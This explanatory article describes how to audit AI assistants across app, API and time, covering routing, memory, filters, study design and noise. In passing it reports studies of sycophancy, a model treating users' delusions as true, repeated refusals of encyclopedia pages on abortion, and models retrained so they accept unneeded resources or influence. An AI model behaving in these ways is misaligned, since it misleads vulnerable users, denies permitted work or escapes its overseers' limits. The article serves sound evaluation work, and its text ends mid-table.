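# Testing the same AI assistant across products and over time

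## What a deployed assistant consists of, and why one test is not enough

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini consists of a large language model, which is a program that produces text a small piece at a time, and the software people use to reach it. Testers study how an assistant behaves by asking it questions and scoring the answers. This is a form of auditing, which Metaxa and Engler (2026) describe in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* as repeatedly querying a system with controlled inputs to learn about its behaviour without inside access.

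Testers often send their questions on one occasion through the API, the interface that software uses to send prompts to a model, and publish a score under the assistant's name. Most users type into a phone app or a web page instead. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a billion people use ChatGPT each week. The answers they get depend on parts of the product that an API test leaves out, and the provider can change any of these parts from one week to the next.

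### Model, product, surface

Suppose a woman has cooked too much rice and asks an assistant on her phone how long it will keep. A model produces the reply. The model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that were set by training. The product is everything the company has built around the model, including the app, her account, the saved history, the company's standing instructions and the search tool. Each way of reaching the assistant is called a surface. Her phone app is one surface, the web page she opens at work is another, and the assistant button in her word processor is a third. Testers use the term "chat interface" for the consumer app or web page where people talk to the assistant.

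Her exchange about the rice, including the follow-up about reheating, is one session. If she opens a new conversation the next day to ask about soup, she starts a second session. The product may add memory to it, meaning information stored from the first session, such as the fact that she cooks for two.

A recipe website might put the same assistant on its own pages. Its developer uses the API and has to name a model. If the developer names a snapshot, a dated version that the provider says will not change, readers get answers from the same weights in March and in June. The developer could instead use an alias, a name that the provider can point at a new version, and then the model can change without anyone at the website editing the code.

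In practice, the form of a model's name doesn't show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers developers a name that points to whichever Instant model (the quick-answer kind) ChatGPT currently uses, according to OpenAI's *chat-latest*. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, and each entry uses the word "snapshot" for what is plainly an alias. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has changed its convention between generations. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic says people commonly mistake names of this newer kind for aliases.

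### From the prompt to the answer

The Stanford audit *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from prompt to answer into nine layers. The layers appear here in the audit's order.

**Input handling.** Software first converts what the user typed or attached into a form the model accepts. A chat interface may repackage the text on the way, whereas a developer using the API writes the whole request. Images need more conversion than text, and the conversion can go wrong. OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to developers on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded how the models handled images in the API and in Codex, its coding product. The company advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations.

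**Account and routing.** The provider's software then picks a model for the request, unless the request comes through the API, where the developer names one. In an app, the choice depends on the subscription, the menu setting, how much the user has already asked that week, and possibly an experiment to which the provider has assigned the account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as it stood in early December 2026, lists GPT-5.6 Luna for Free users and GPT-6 as an option for paying ones. With the menu left on "Latest", one paying customer may get GPT-6.2 and another GPT-6, depending on whether the newer menu has reached their account. A customer on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro drops automatically to GPT-5.6. Some fallbacks are harder to see. In March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, paying users who hit a limit went to GPT-5.4 mini,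 which they could not select themselves.

**User context and memory.** Custom instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and memory from past sessions are all added to the prompt. On the API, the model receives only what the developer sends. Metaxa and Engler date the shift towards personalisation to OpenAI's 2024 memory feature, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Perplexity and xAI later matched with similar features. The stored material can include a user's name, job and location, a preference for short answers, whole past chats and files on the user's computer. It grows with use, so this layer can change for one user without changing for anyone else.

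Most chat products put a **system prompt**, which the user does not see, before the conversation. Claude's web, desktop and phone apps use one to supply current facts and encourage certain behaviours. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the company revises this text periodically and that the revisions do not apply to the API. For each current model, Anthropic publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search off. It does not publish the versions for chats with search on, so a tester who copies the public text into an API request still lacks the instructions most relevant to a search question.

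**Sampling and reasoning settings.** A model assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature makes unlikely words more or less probable in the draw. Another setting, reasoning effort, governs how much intermediate text the model produces before it answers. Chat products choose defaults for both. Developers on the API can often choose their own, though less often than they once could. GPT-6 Astra, for example, accepts no custom temperature. Defaults also change over time. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium because long waits had made the screen appear frozen. Users complained that the tool had become less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *An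 update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the API was unaffected, so a tester who used only the API would not have detected the change.

**Serving hardware.** The same weights can run on different machines. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and sells access through its own API and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. It aims for equal quality on all of them but has sometimes fallen short. In August 2025, a routing error made some of Claude Sonnet 4's answers worse by sending requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that 16% of requests were affected in the worst hour, while the share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first request went to a wrong server was likely to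 have follow-ups sent there too. Five questions in one session could therefore all be affected by a fault that might not affect any of five questions from different users.

**Model weights.** Products can use different weights under the same model name. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode and left the earlier version running in Codex and in ChatGPT's Work mode. Both versions kept the name GPT-5.6 Sol, so the accompanying safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes them by month, as the July and August versions. Weights can also differ by device, since an assistant that runs on the phone itself usually uses a smaller and weaker model than one that runs in a data centre.

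**Tools.** Many assistants can search the web, run code or open files. A chat product may start a search without being asked, while an API request uses no tools unless the developer has switched them on. When an assistant searches, its answer also depends on what is on the web that day, so the answer to a question about an election will change with the news even if the provider changes nothing in the product.

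**Output filters and display.** Filters screen what goes into the model and what comes out, and the product then formats the result, adding citations or headings. OpenAI ran the August tests for disallowed content on the model without these safeguards. In the product, it adds another safeguard against graphic sexual content and stricter protections for users it believes to be under 18. The published scores therefore describe the model, not the full product, and two people using the same app can have different filters depending on how old they appear to be.

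A filter can also change which model answers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered questions on some sensitive topics, according to Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* refers developers to a setting for retrying refused requests on another Claude model. A developer who has not used this setting may get a refusal where an app user gets an answer from Opus.

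Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that a tester cannot examine these layers one at a time and add up the effects, because the parts act on each other. They call each part a component and the whole that a user meets an application, and they note that one party's application is often another party's component. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the combined text as a crisis, and that label sends the request down a different path, which ends in a therapeutic reply and a formal report. Each component did roughly what its makers intended. A test of the language model alone would have found nothing wrong, and a test of the classifier might not have either.

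Each company in such a chain usually sees only the part it runs, and an outside tester sees only the prompt and the answer. Neumann and Singh accept that testing the whole application captures the combined effect, but they object that it doesn't explain the cause. That limitation is acceptable for someone who wants to know what users receive, and a second investigation can look for the cause later.

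### Why an answer that nobody recorded is lost

Metaxa and Engler, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, published their case for continuous testing in August 2026. They say AI assistants are difficult to test because they are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalised (DEEP).

*Dynamic* covers random variation between responses, changes to the web pages that search tools read, and changes by the provider. Companies announce many new versions but disclose system prompts less consistently, and an outsider can never rule out an unannounced change. *Embedded* and *personalised* cover the layers already described, such as filters, devices and memory.

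Metaxa and Engler's argument rests mostly on the fact that AI answers are ephemeral. An AI-written summary on a search page disappears when the user closes the page, and so does a ChatGPT conversation held without logging in. Subscribers may have a history, but the company holds it. Even a perfect archive of real conversations would lack answers to questions nobody asked. In Metaxa and Engler's example, a voter asks ChatGPT about eligibility for a state primary, and the answer may differ from the one a week earlier. A scholar who wonders after the election whether such answers kept people from voting cannot go back and ask. They therefore propose putting the same questions to the assistants every day or every week and keeping the answers, before anyone knows which will matter.

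A researcher can partly get around this by putting new questions to last spring's model while the provider keeps a snapshot available. The snapshot preserves the weights, but not the system prompt, search results or filters that surrounded the model in last spring's app. Snapshots also expire. Anthropic has promised only that it won't retire Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, before June 2027. A snapshot may be enough to support a claim about the model alone, but I would not rely on one for a claim about what people saw.

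### Three kinds of variation

An assistant's answer to the same question can vary between surfaces, sessions and dates. A tester can detect variation between surfaces by asking the question in the app and through the API on the same day. Any of the nine layers can cause this variation.

An assistant can behave differently between sessions on the same surface, depending on what the user has said before or how long the conversation has run. From 26 March to 10 April 2026, a bug in Claude Code deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, but only in sessions that had at some point been idle for more than an hour. Users found the tool forgetful and repetitive. A tester who opened a fresh session for each question, which is otherwise good practice, would never have triggered the bug.

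Variation between dates is a difference in the assistant's behavior when the surface, the account and the state of the session are the same and only the date differs. New weights, a revised system prompt or a changed web page can cause it. Working out which version answered is a separate problem for the tester.

A careless design mixes the three up. If a team tests the app in March and the API in May, the difference between the two scores may come from the surface or from the two months. If it uses a single account for a whole season with memory switched on, an apparent change in the product may come only from the account's growing history. Providers have the same trouble, even with better information. The Claude Code bug overlapped with the lowered effort setting, and a faulty line in the system prompt followed a few days after the bug was fixed. Each affected different users at different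 times, and Anthropic reports that together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which its own evaluations at first failed to reproduce. Scores also vary by chance, since the same model can answer the same prompt differently a minute later.

The later steps use an invented example in which a team tests one assistant on three surfaces (its chat app, its API and an office tool that embeds it). The team has 80 questions, called items, and asks each one 5 times on each surface, which gives 5 repeats. It does this once a week for 12 weeks. Each weekly round, called a wave, produces 1,200 answers, for a total of 14,400.

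## Choosing the claim and laying out the test

Before writing any questions, a team should turn its claim into a quantity it could calculate and work out which sets of answers it has to compare. Checking that "the app behaves like the API" takes answers from both on the same day, while checking that "the app got worse in March" takes answers from the app alone on many days.

### Four claims and the comparison each one needs

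To test the claim that "the app behaves like the API", a team takes the difference between the app's and the API's scores on each item and averages it over the items. Both answers to an item have to be collected at the same time, or a change over time gets mixed into the difference. Wang and colleagues wrote software that held every browser and API session until all of them had the prompt ready, then sent the prompts within seconds of each other. They ran each item five times in fresh chats and matched each app model to the closest API name they could find, which is about the best match an outsider can make. The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, but some gaps were much larger. On a flattery test that tells a moral dispute in two opposite versions and checks whether the assistant sides with the narrator both times, the gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 28.4 points. A team that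 cares about flattery should name it in the claim, because an overall average can hide a gap that large.

"Behaves like" also needs a margin, because a small test will often find no difference between surfaces that do differ. The team has to decide beforehand how large a difference it would treat as negligible, perhaps 5 points, and then show that the whole plausible range for the difference falls within that margin. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how small a change such tests can detect by training two small open models on bad medical advice. With 30 questions, some of the comparisons that found no change could not rule out a 5-point change.

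"Behaviour changed in March" is a claim about one surface over time. The team needs a pinned control as well, meaning a system that should not change, and tests it on the same dates. The quantity is then:

(app after − app before) − (control after − control before)

If scores for the assistant and a comparison model fall together, the fault probably lies in the testing. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) came close to this design, using 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user brought ChatGPT delusions and conspiracy theories. In October 2025, the model behind the API name gpt-5-chat-latest showed far more helpful behaviours, such as suggesting outside help, than harmful ones, such as treating a delusion as true. In mid-August, the model behind the same name had shown roughly ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones. The August answers came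 from an existing benchmark, Spiral-Bench, so a difference in procedure might have explained the reversal. But both rounds included GPT-4o, and its scores hardly changed, which is evidence against that explanation. Two rounds still can't show when the change happened. To date a change to March, a team needs several rounds before March and several after.

To test the claim that the assistant behaves worse for returning users, the tester compares accounts with a history to accounts without one, on the same items, surface and day. The tester has to assign the histories at random, because real long-standing users and real newcomers may pay for different plans and ask for different things. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a trial of this kind, in which people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot kept nothing between sessions, another's received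 summaries of the earlier sessions, and a third's received a summary of a questionnaire that each person had filled in at the start. If the questionnaire group's results shift as much as those of the group with session summaries, then information about the user is enough to produce the effect, without any build-up of sessions. A team with no volunteers can do something similar by giving simulated-user accounts the profile and history of an invented person.

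"The average user sees this" is the hardest of the four claims to test. It describes an average over users, weighted by how many people have each plan and use each surface, so repeating a prompt thousands of times from a researcher's account isn't enough. Testing it requires a field evaluation, in which real users give the researchers' prompts to the assistant from their own accounts. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) used this method with ChatGPT and Gemini users, asking which plan they had and guiding them through uploading the assistant's memory of them. Its instructions also sent ChatGPT users to a link that selected one model, GPT-4o mini. That is sensible for studying personalisation, but it removes the routing that normally decides which model a person gets. To test a claim about the average user, the team should leave each user's model selection unchanged. It should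 also expect volunteers who will upload their chatbot's memory to be somewhat unusual.

### The grid, and what each cut costs

The four claims use the same five dimensions: surface, item, repeat, session history and wave. In a crossed grid, every item is tested on every surface in every wave, with every kind of session history and the same number of repeats. Any two cells that differ in only one dimension then give a fair comparison.

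The invented team's 14,400 answers (3 surfaces × 80 items × 5 repeats × 12 weekly waves) fill such a grid. Each surface produces 80 × 5 = 400 answers per wave, so the team can compare 400 app answers with 400 API answers from the same week, item by item. Session history has only one level here because every session starts fresh with memory off. Adding a second set of accounts with histories would double the total to 28,800.

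Most teams will have to cut something. The table shows what the invented team would lose with each cut, taken one at a time.

| Cut | Answers left | What the team loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surfaces, 3 to 1 | 4,800 | Any comparison between products |
| Items, 80 to 20 | 3,600 | Coverage of topics, and much of its precision |
| Repeats, 5 to 1 | 2,880 | A way to tell a changed answer from ordinary chance variation |
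| Waves, 12 to 2 | 2,400 | The date of a change, and any change that came and went |
| Session histories, 2 to 1 | 14,400 of 28,800 | Any claim about returning users |

A single attempt can miss a refusal that the model usually gives, so repeats matter even though the grid looks complete without them. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that asks models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics and records refusals, with one attempt per page per round. GPT-4.1 had never refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular rounds, but it refused 75 times when the researchers asked 100 times. At that rate, a single attempt would record "not refused" one time in four.

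Repeats don't make up for having too few items, however. The right balance between the two depends on how much the answers vary, which a small pilot can show. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a protocol for auditing which brands assistants recommend, derives the number of repeats from a pilot and withdraws an earlier set of fixed counts.

A team can also skip some tests in the grid, as long as it skips them at regular intervals. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tests most of its models every day and the most expensive ones less often. The invented team could test its office tool only in every second wave. It should then compare the office tool with the app using only those waves, because it would have no office tool results for the other six.

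### Choosing the items

Fixed items make waves comparable, and everything the assistant reads has to be fixed too. Dai and colleagues saved each Wikipedia page by its revision number so that later edits could not alter the test. The choice of items matters less for comparing surfaces than for producing a standalone score. Wang and colleagues cut six standard tests from 28,659 items to 858 because collecting answers in the apps was slow. They could do this because they were measuring the difference between surfaces on the same items, not trying to reproduce the full tests' scores.

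Difficulty also matters, because an item the assistant always gets right can reveal a decline but not an improvement. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, used a pilot to find a physics question that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. A pilot can mislead if the team keeps the items whose scores changed most, since some of those changes are due to chance. Kaplan chose two topics because they had shown the clearest shifts in a preliminary run, then wrote new questions for them. On one topic, the drop was about 18 points in the preliminary run and 12 with the new questions.

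Fixed items also become less reliable over time, because they may get into a model's training data and raise its score without any gain in ability. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues keep their questions unpublished for this reason. That prevents copying from the web, but the provider still receives every prompt. In the invented example, each item reaches the provider's systems 180 times in 12 weeks. The team could add 20 fresh items to each wave, drawn at random from a pool written before the first wave, which would mean 300 more answers per wave. If scores rose on the fixed items but not on the fresh ones, that would suggest the fixed items had leaked into the training data.

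Paraphrases show whether a result depends on one particular wording. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings and treated the question, not the wording, as the unit of analysis, because answers to the same question tend to be correlated. In Kaplan's data, this correlation made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large, so ignoring it can greatly understate the uncertainty. Sixteen questions in five wordings each would fill the invented team's 80 places but provide only 16 independent questions.

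Some behaviour appears only over many turns, so an item can also be a scripted conversation. Kirgis and colleagues began with 14 opening messages and had another model, Kimi K2, play the user for 20 turns. In the chat app, GPT-4o's suggestions to seek help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased towards the end. A five-turn script would have made GPT-4o look more careful than GPT-5, though the two did about equally well over the full conversation.

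A tester could more simply replay a recorded conversation and collect only the last answer, but the assistant would then continue from replies it did not write. Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) argue that this hides the consequences of the assistant's own choices. In *AMEMGYM*, a test of assistants' memory, they fix the facts about an invented user, the dates on which those facts change and the first message of each session, and let a simulated user improvise the rest. The assistant answers the same ten questions about each user at the start and after each of ten periods, and the right answer may differ each time. No two conversations are the same after the opening message, so the tester should compare whole conversations rather than, say, the seventh turn in each.

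The right answers to questions about current events change with the news, so these questions need a dated answer key. An API model without web search will slowly fall behind on them even if the model itself doesn't change, while the app, which can search, will keep up. The growing gap will look like a change in one of the products. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing tasks that need no web search. A team that wants to know what voters or patients read has to include questions about current events. It should score them against the answer key for the day of the wave and report them separately from the rest.

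### When to test, and what to test alongside

The interval between waves limits how closely a team can date a change. For example, Anthropic lowered the effort setting in Claude Code for just under five weeks. A team testing weekly would have run four or five waves in that time, but a team testing monthly would have run only one or two, and a single low score is easy to dismiss as chance.

Collection time and money limit how short the interval between rounds can be. Dai and colleagues query their chat models once a fortnight because each round takes about ten days. GardenBench can run daily because its hundred or so short questions cost less than $50 a round through APIs. Collecting answers from apps is slower. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 prompts per three-hour window, and at that pace the invented team would need three windows to collect its 400 app answers.

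The time of day may also matter. Tschisgale and Wulff put their physics question to one GPT-4o snapshot ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no long-term drift, but they attribute about 20% of the variation between time points to daily and weekly rhythms, with a swing of up to 14% of the scale. They suspect that answers get worse when servers are busy. The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest, because it comes from one question and one model. They also checked nearly 90 frequencies with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, and found six peaks where noise alone would produce four or five.

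Still, guarding against such a rhythm takes little effort. GardenBench runs at 2 a.m. every day, which keeps the days comparable but leaves the afternoons untested. The invented team could spread each item's five repeats over different days and hours, use the same timetable every week, and send each repeat to all three surfaces at the same time. If the provider updates the product midweek, the team can tell from the timestamps which answers came before the update.

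An extra wave is justified after an announced update, an outage or a result that looks wrong. In September 2025, AI Watchman recorded a jump in GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion. Dai and colleagues then asked the model for the "Abortion" page 100 times, and it explicitly refused 88 times and avoided the task the other 12. To check whether it had begun refusing everything, they also asked 100 times for an unrelated page, "Skilled worker", which it never refused. Results from extra waves should stay out of the regular series, because a team that tests more after bad news would otherwise over-represent bad weeks in its record.

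Two pinned controls, a snapshot on the provider's API and an open-weight model, are better than one for the regular waves. The snapshot runs on the provider's servers, and as Żatuchin points out, the provider can alter those servers or the safety filters without changing the version name. The open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, runs on the team's own machine, where the provider cannot change it. If the local model's score changes, the team should suspect its own software or its judge, the person or model that scores the answers. If only the snapshot's and the app's scores change, the cause is probably in the provider's servers or filters. If only the app's score changes, something in the product has changed. Each control would require 4,800 more answers (80 × 5 × 12) from the invented team.

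Kaplan ran the unmodified model as a control in every session, and its scores differed by up to about 3 points between servers. So Kaplan did not treat differences of that size as change when comparing results across servers.

### Writing the rules down first

With 3 surfaces, 80 items and 12 waves, chance alone will make some item appear to have changed. Testers can guard against this by stating in advance, in a document with a reliable date, what will count as a result. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) lists what to fix before the run: the task, model, interface, tools, budget, baseline, rules for valid answers, stopping procedure and statistical analysis. The paper is about AI research agents, but its list suits product tests too.

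Late and missing answers deserve the most attention. GardenBench counts an answer that takes more than five minutes as wrong. Kimi K2.6 ran over the limit 8% of the time, so a slow week at the provider would look like a loss of ability. When a model used up its allowance of text without answering, Kaplan instead asked again, up to three times. A later experiment suggested that asking again had hidden some of the change, because the longest deliberations showed more of it. Either rule is defensible if the team chooses it before seeing the answers.

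Loose wording in a plan can invalidate the test. The plan for *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) set a margin of 2 points and added that a claim's own margin would also apply if the claim included one. No claim did, but a misreading of that clause raised the number of claims that failed a planning threshold from 1 of 12 to 5. A second ruling changed the number to 4, which remained public for ten days.

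A plan also has to cover model versions that do not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did this with a registration on 25 March 2026 that fixed the data, settings, exclusions and thresholds and defined which future models would qualify. Six models qualified, of which the first served as the confirmatory test and the later ones counted as exploration. A team monitoring an app can likewise register in advance what it will do when a new model appears in the menu.

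The stopping rule for the invented example could be to run all 12 waves regardless of early results, unless the provider withdraws a surface or closes the accounts. A team that stops at the first week with a striking result will tend to report one that arose by chance.

The record should show any changes to the test plan. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) permits an amendment only if it leaves the prompts, scoring and order of calls unchanged, and it reports that its researchers once waived a stopping rule. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), one run began 18 seconds after its rules went into a public-style version history, and the results file includes that version's identifier.

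Rehearsing the analysis on synthetic data before the first wave helps, but that data must be removed afterward. Żatuchin had to correct the first version of *The Dice Roll Method* because several of its results matched the output of a synthetic-data generator left in the analysis code.

### Common faults and how they show

If a team tests the app in March and the API in May, it will have no May answers from the app and no March answers from the API, and later analysis can't fill those gaps. A long collection period doesn't cause this problem by itself. Wang and colleagues collected answers from 6 March to 24 May 2026, but they sent each item to both surfaces at the same time.

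Changing the procedure midway produces a sudden shift in the results that day. Starting on 15 August 2025, AI Watchman shortened any text that a GPT model refused as too long and submitted it again. In the first round for GPT-4.1, 103 of its 166 refusals were due to length, so a drop in its refusals after that date could come partly from the second attempt. Running one wave under both procedures would measure the effect of the change.

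If scores drift on an account that has had memory on all season but stay steady on a new one, the old account's history is the likely cause. If a team counts paraphrases as independent questions, its error ranges will be too narrow. The team can catch this error with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged system. About 5% of these comparisons should show a difference at the usual threshold, and Kaplan's main set gave 2 in 40. A much higher share means the team is detecting changes that didn't happen.

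A fixed timetable can recreate the March-and-May problem on a small scale. If the app always runs on Monday and the API always on Friday, any difference between the days will look like a gap between the surfaces in every wave. The team can check for this by swapping the days for one wave.

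## Telling a real difference from noise

In the invented example, the team asks one item five times in the chat app and gets four passes. Through the API, the same item gets three passes out of five. That is a gap of 20 percentage points, but five more answers from the app could easily have included only three passes. Before the team can say that two surfaces or two waves differ, it has to know how much its scores vary when nothing has changed.

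### Why identical prompts get different answers

Most of the variation comes from sampling, the random choice of each token (a word or part of one), because a different choice early on can change the rest of the answer. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) ran the same prompts 20 or 30 times on GPT-4o mini, through the API, and on a small Llama model, on a local machine. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced new wording.

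At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so every run should give the same text. Nicholson still found that the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for the Llama model. A model that never varied would have scored 3% to 5%, which is one distinct answer in 30 or 20 runs. The study was small and compared only wording, so a harmless rephrasing counted as much as a reversed recommendation.

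*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces these leftover differences to rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition matters. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and it splits up the additions differently depending on the batch's size. The last digits of a calculation therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines also ran the same multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got identical results, which is evidence against a cause engineers had often blamed, processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order.

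Rounding changes the text only where two tokens are almost equally probable. The company asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers made the order of addition the same for every batch size, a property called batch invariance, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change also made the software slower, and a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) adopts the same explanation and fix for SGLang, a program for running models. Outside testers can't turn on this fix in another company's product.

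Differences in hardware and batch size can have a large effect on scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a short set of competition maths problems, had a standard deviation of 9 points across the combinations. With a 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, it was about 1 point with the 16-bit format. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and at many of those tokens the top two candidates are nearly tied.

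*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding alters the probabilities themselves, so it may affect answers at ordinary temperatures too. A team that spreads its repeats over busy and quiet hours doesn't need to measure this effect separately, because the variation between repeats includes it.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, which a team could do on the API. At temperature zero, the model gives its more likely answer to a true/false item every time, so it always gets right the items it usually got right and always gets the others wrong. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, this triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the items can't reduce that variance. The team would also be testing a setting that the app's users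 may never get.

### Test-retest agreement

Test-retest agreement is the probability that two repeats of an item get the same score. If the assistant passes an item with probability p, two repeats both pass with probability p² and both fail with probability (1 − p)², so the agreement is

p² + (1 − p)²

When p = 0.9, the probability of agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An app and an API that served exactly the same thing would therefore disagree on such an item 18% of the time, which is the right baseline for comparing them. Agreement is lowest, at 0.5, when p = 0.5.

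The average score doesn't determine the agreement. If the assistant passes each of 80 items 90% of the time, the average is 90% and the agreement is 0.82. If it always passes 72 of them and always fails the other 8, the average is the same but the agreement is 1. To estimate agreement from data, the team calculates the fraction of pairs of results that match for each item, then averages over items. An item with four passes and one fail has ten pairs, of which six match, so it scores 0.6.

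A test led by Washington State University shows how easily people can misread such figures. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from business research articles was true or false. They ran the test on GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and on GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80%, and what they call consistency rose from 80.2% to 86.8%.

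| Outcome over ten identical prompts | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Mixed | 19.8% | 13.2% |

The consistency figures are the share of hypotheses that got the same answer all ten times, right or wrong. Cicek and colleagues stress that over a quarter of the hypotheses in 2025 got at least one wrong answer, but about half of those got the same wrong answer every time, which is a problem of accuracy rather than consistency.

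Requiring ten matching answers is also much stricter than requiring two. An item with p = 0.9 gives ten matching answers only 35% of the time. Mixed items split between nine to one and five to five, so test-retest agreement is between 93% and 97% in 2025 and between 89% and 96% in 2024. Both models are now old, and because the comparison is between two models, it can't show that either one drifted.

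High test-retest agreement does not prove quality either, since a program that always answered "true" would have perfect agreement. In 2025 ChatGPT was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research had failed to support, because it tended to answer "true".

### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

A laboratory checks a scale by weighing the same object twice and then weighing objects of known mass. In October 2026, Kaplan applied that routine to language models to measure whether retraining had changed a model's behaviour. Kaplan adapted the method from *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), which had tested whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse. The main questions in the October work concerned self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down resources or influence that its task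 doesn't require. A second model, the judge, labelled each answer acceptable or not.

The first step is the null test, in which every version of each model answered every question twice and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers. The true difference is zero even if the judge is biased, because a judge that scores too harshly does so equally on both sets. Across 40 versions, the differences on self-interest averaged 0.6 points, but a typical pair of sets differed by about 3 points. Testing once before and once after an update would therefore typically show a difference of about 3 points even if the update had changed nothing.

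A similar check on Cicek and colleagues' 2024 data shows that accuracy varied between the ten identical runs more than chance would usually explain. They treat this as more evidence of inconsistency. But if an unchanged system gave independent random answers, variation this large would occur only about twice in a thousand tries (p = 0.002), so something else may have differed between the runs, perhaps the servers or the way the prompts were sent.

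A test too crude to detect anything would also pass a null test, so Kaplan next created changes of known strength. Each version was retrained on 6,000 medical questions and answers, and a chosen share of these, the dose, was subtly harmful. Kaplan compared each version with one trained only on correct answers to remove the effect of retraining itself. For Qwen3.5-9B with step-by-step reasoning switched off, the share of acceptable self-interest answers fell by about 5 percentage points at a 25% dose, 15 at 50%, 30 at 75% and 43 at 100%.

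Kaplan then worked out where the noise came from. The judge scored 600 stored answers a second time and contradicted itself on 1.5% of them. The null test contains both judge noise and model noise, so subtracting the judge noise leaves the model noise. Any variability beyond these two reflects real differences between questions in how far the model had shifted. The judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and the model's randomness for most of the rest. More questions would have improved the precision, but a better judge would have made little difference.

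Kaplan used the total noise to calculate the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. With 30 self-interest questions in six wordings each, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. Smaller changes were detectable in Qwen with reasoning on because it gave acceptable answers about 95% of the time, and scores that close to the maximum vary little. With 35 harmful requests in one wording each, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points.

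Finally, every finding of "no change" came with a bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. Two examples show why this matters:

| Comparison on self-interest | Measured change | 90% interval | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% dose | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | ±2.9 |
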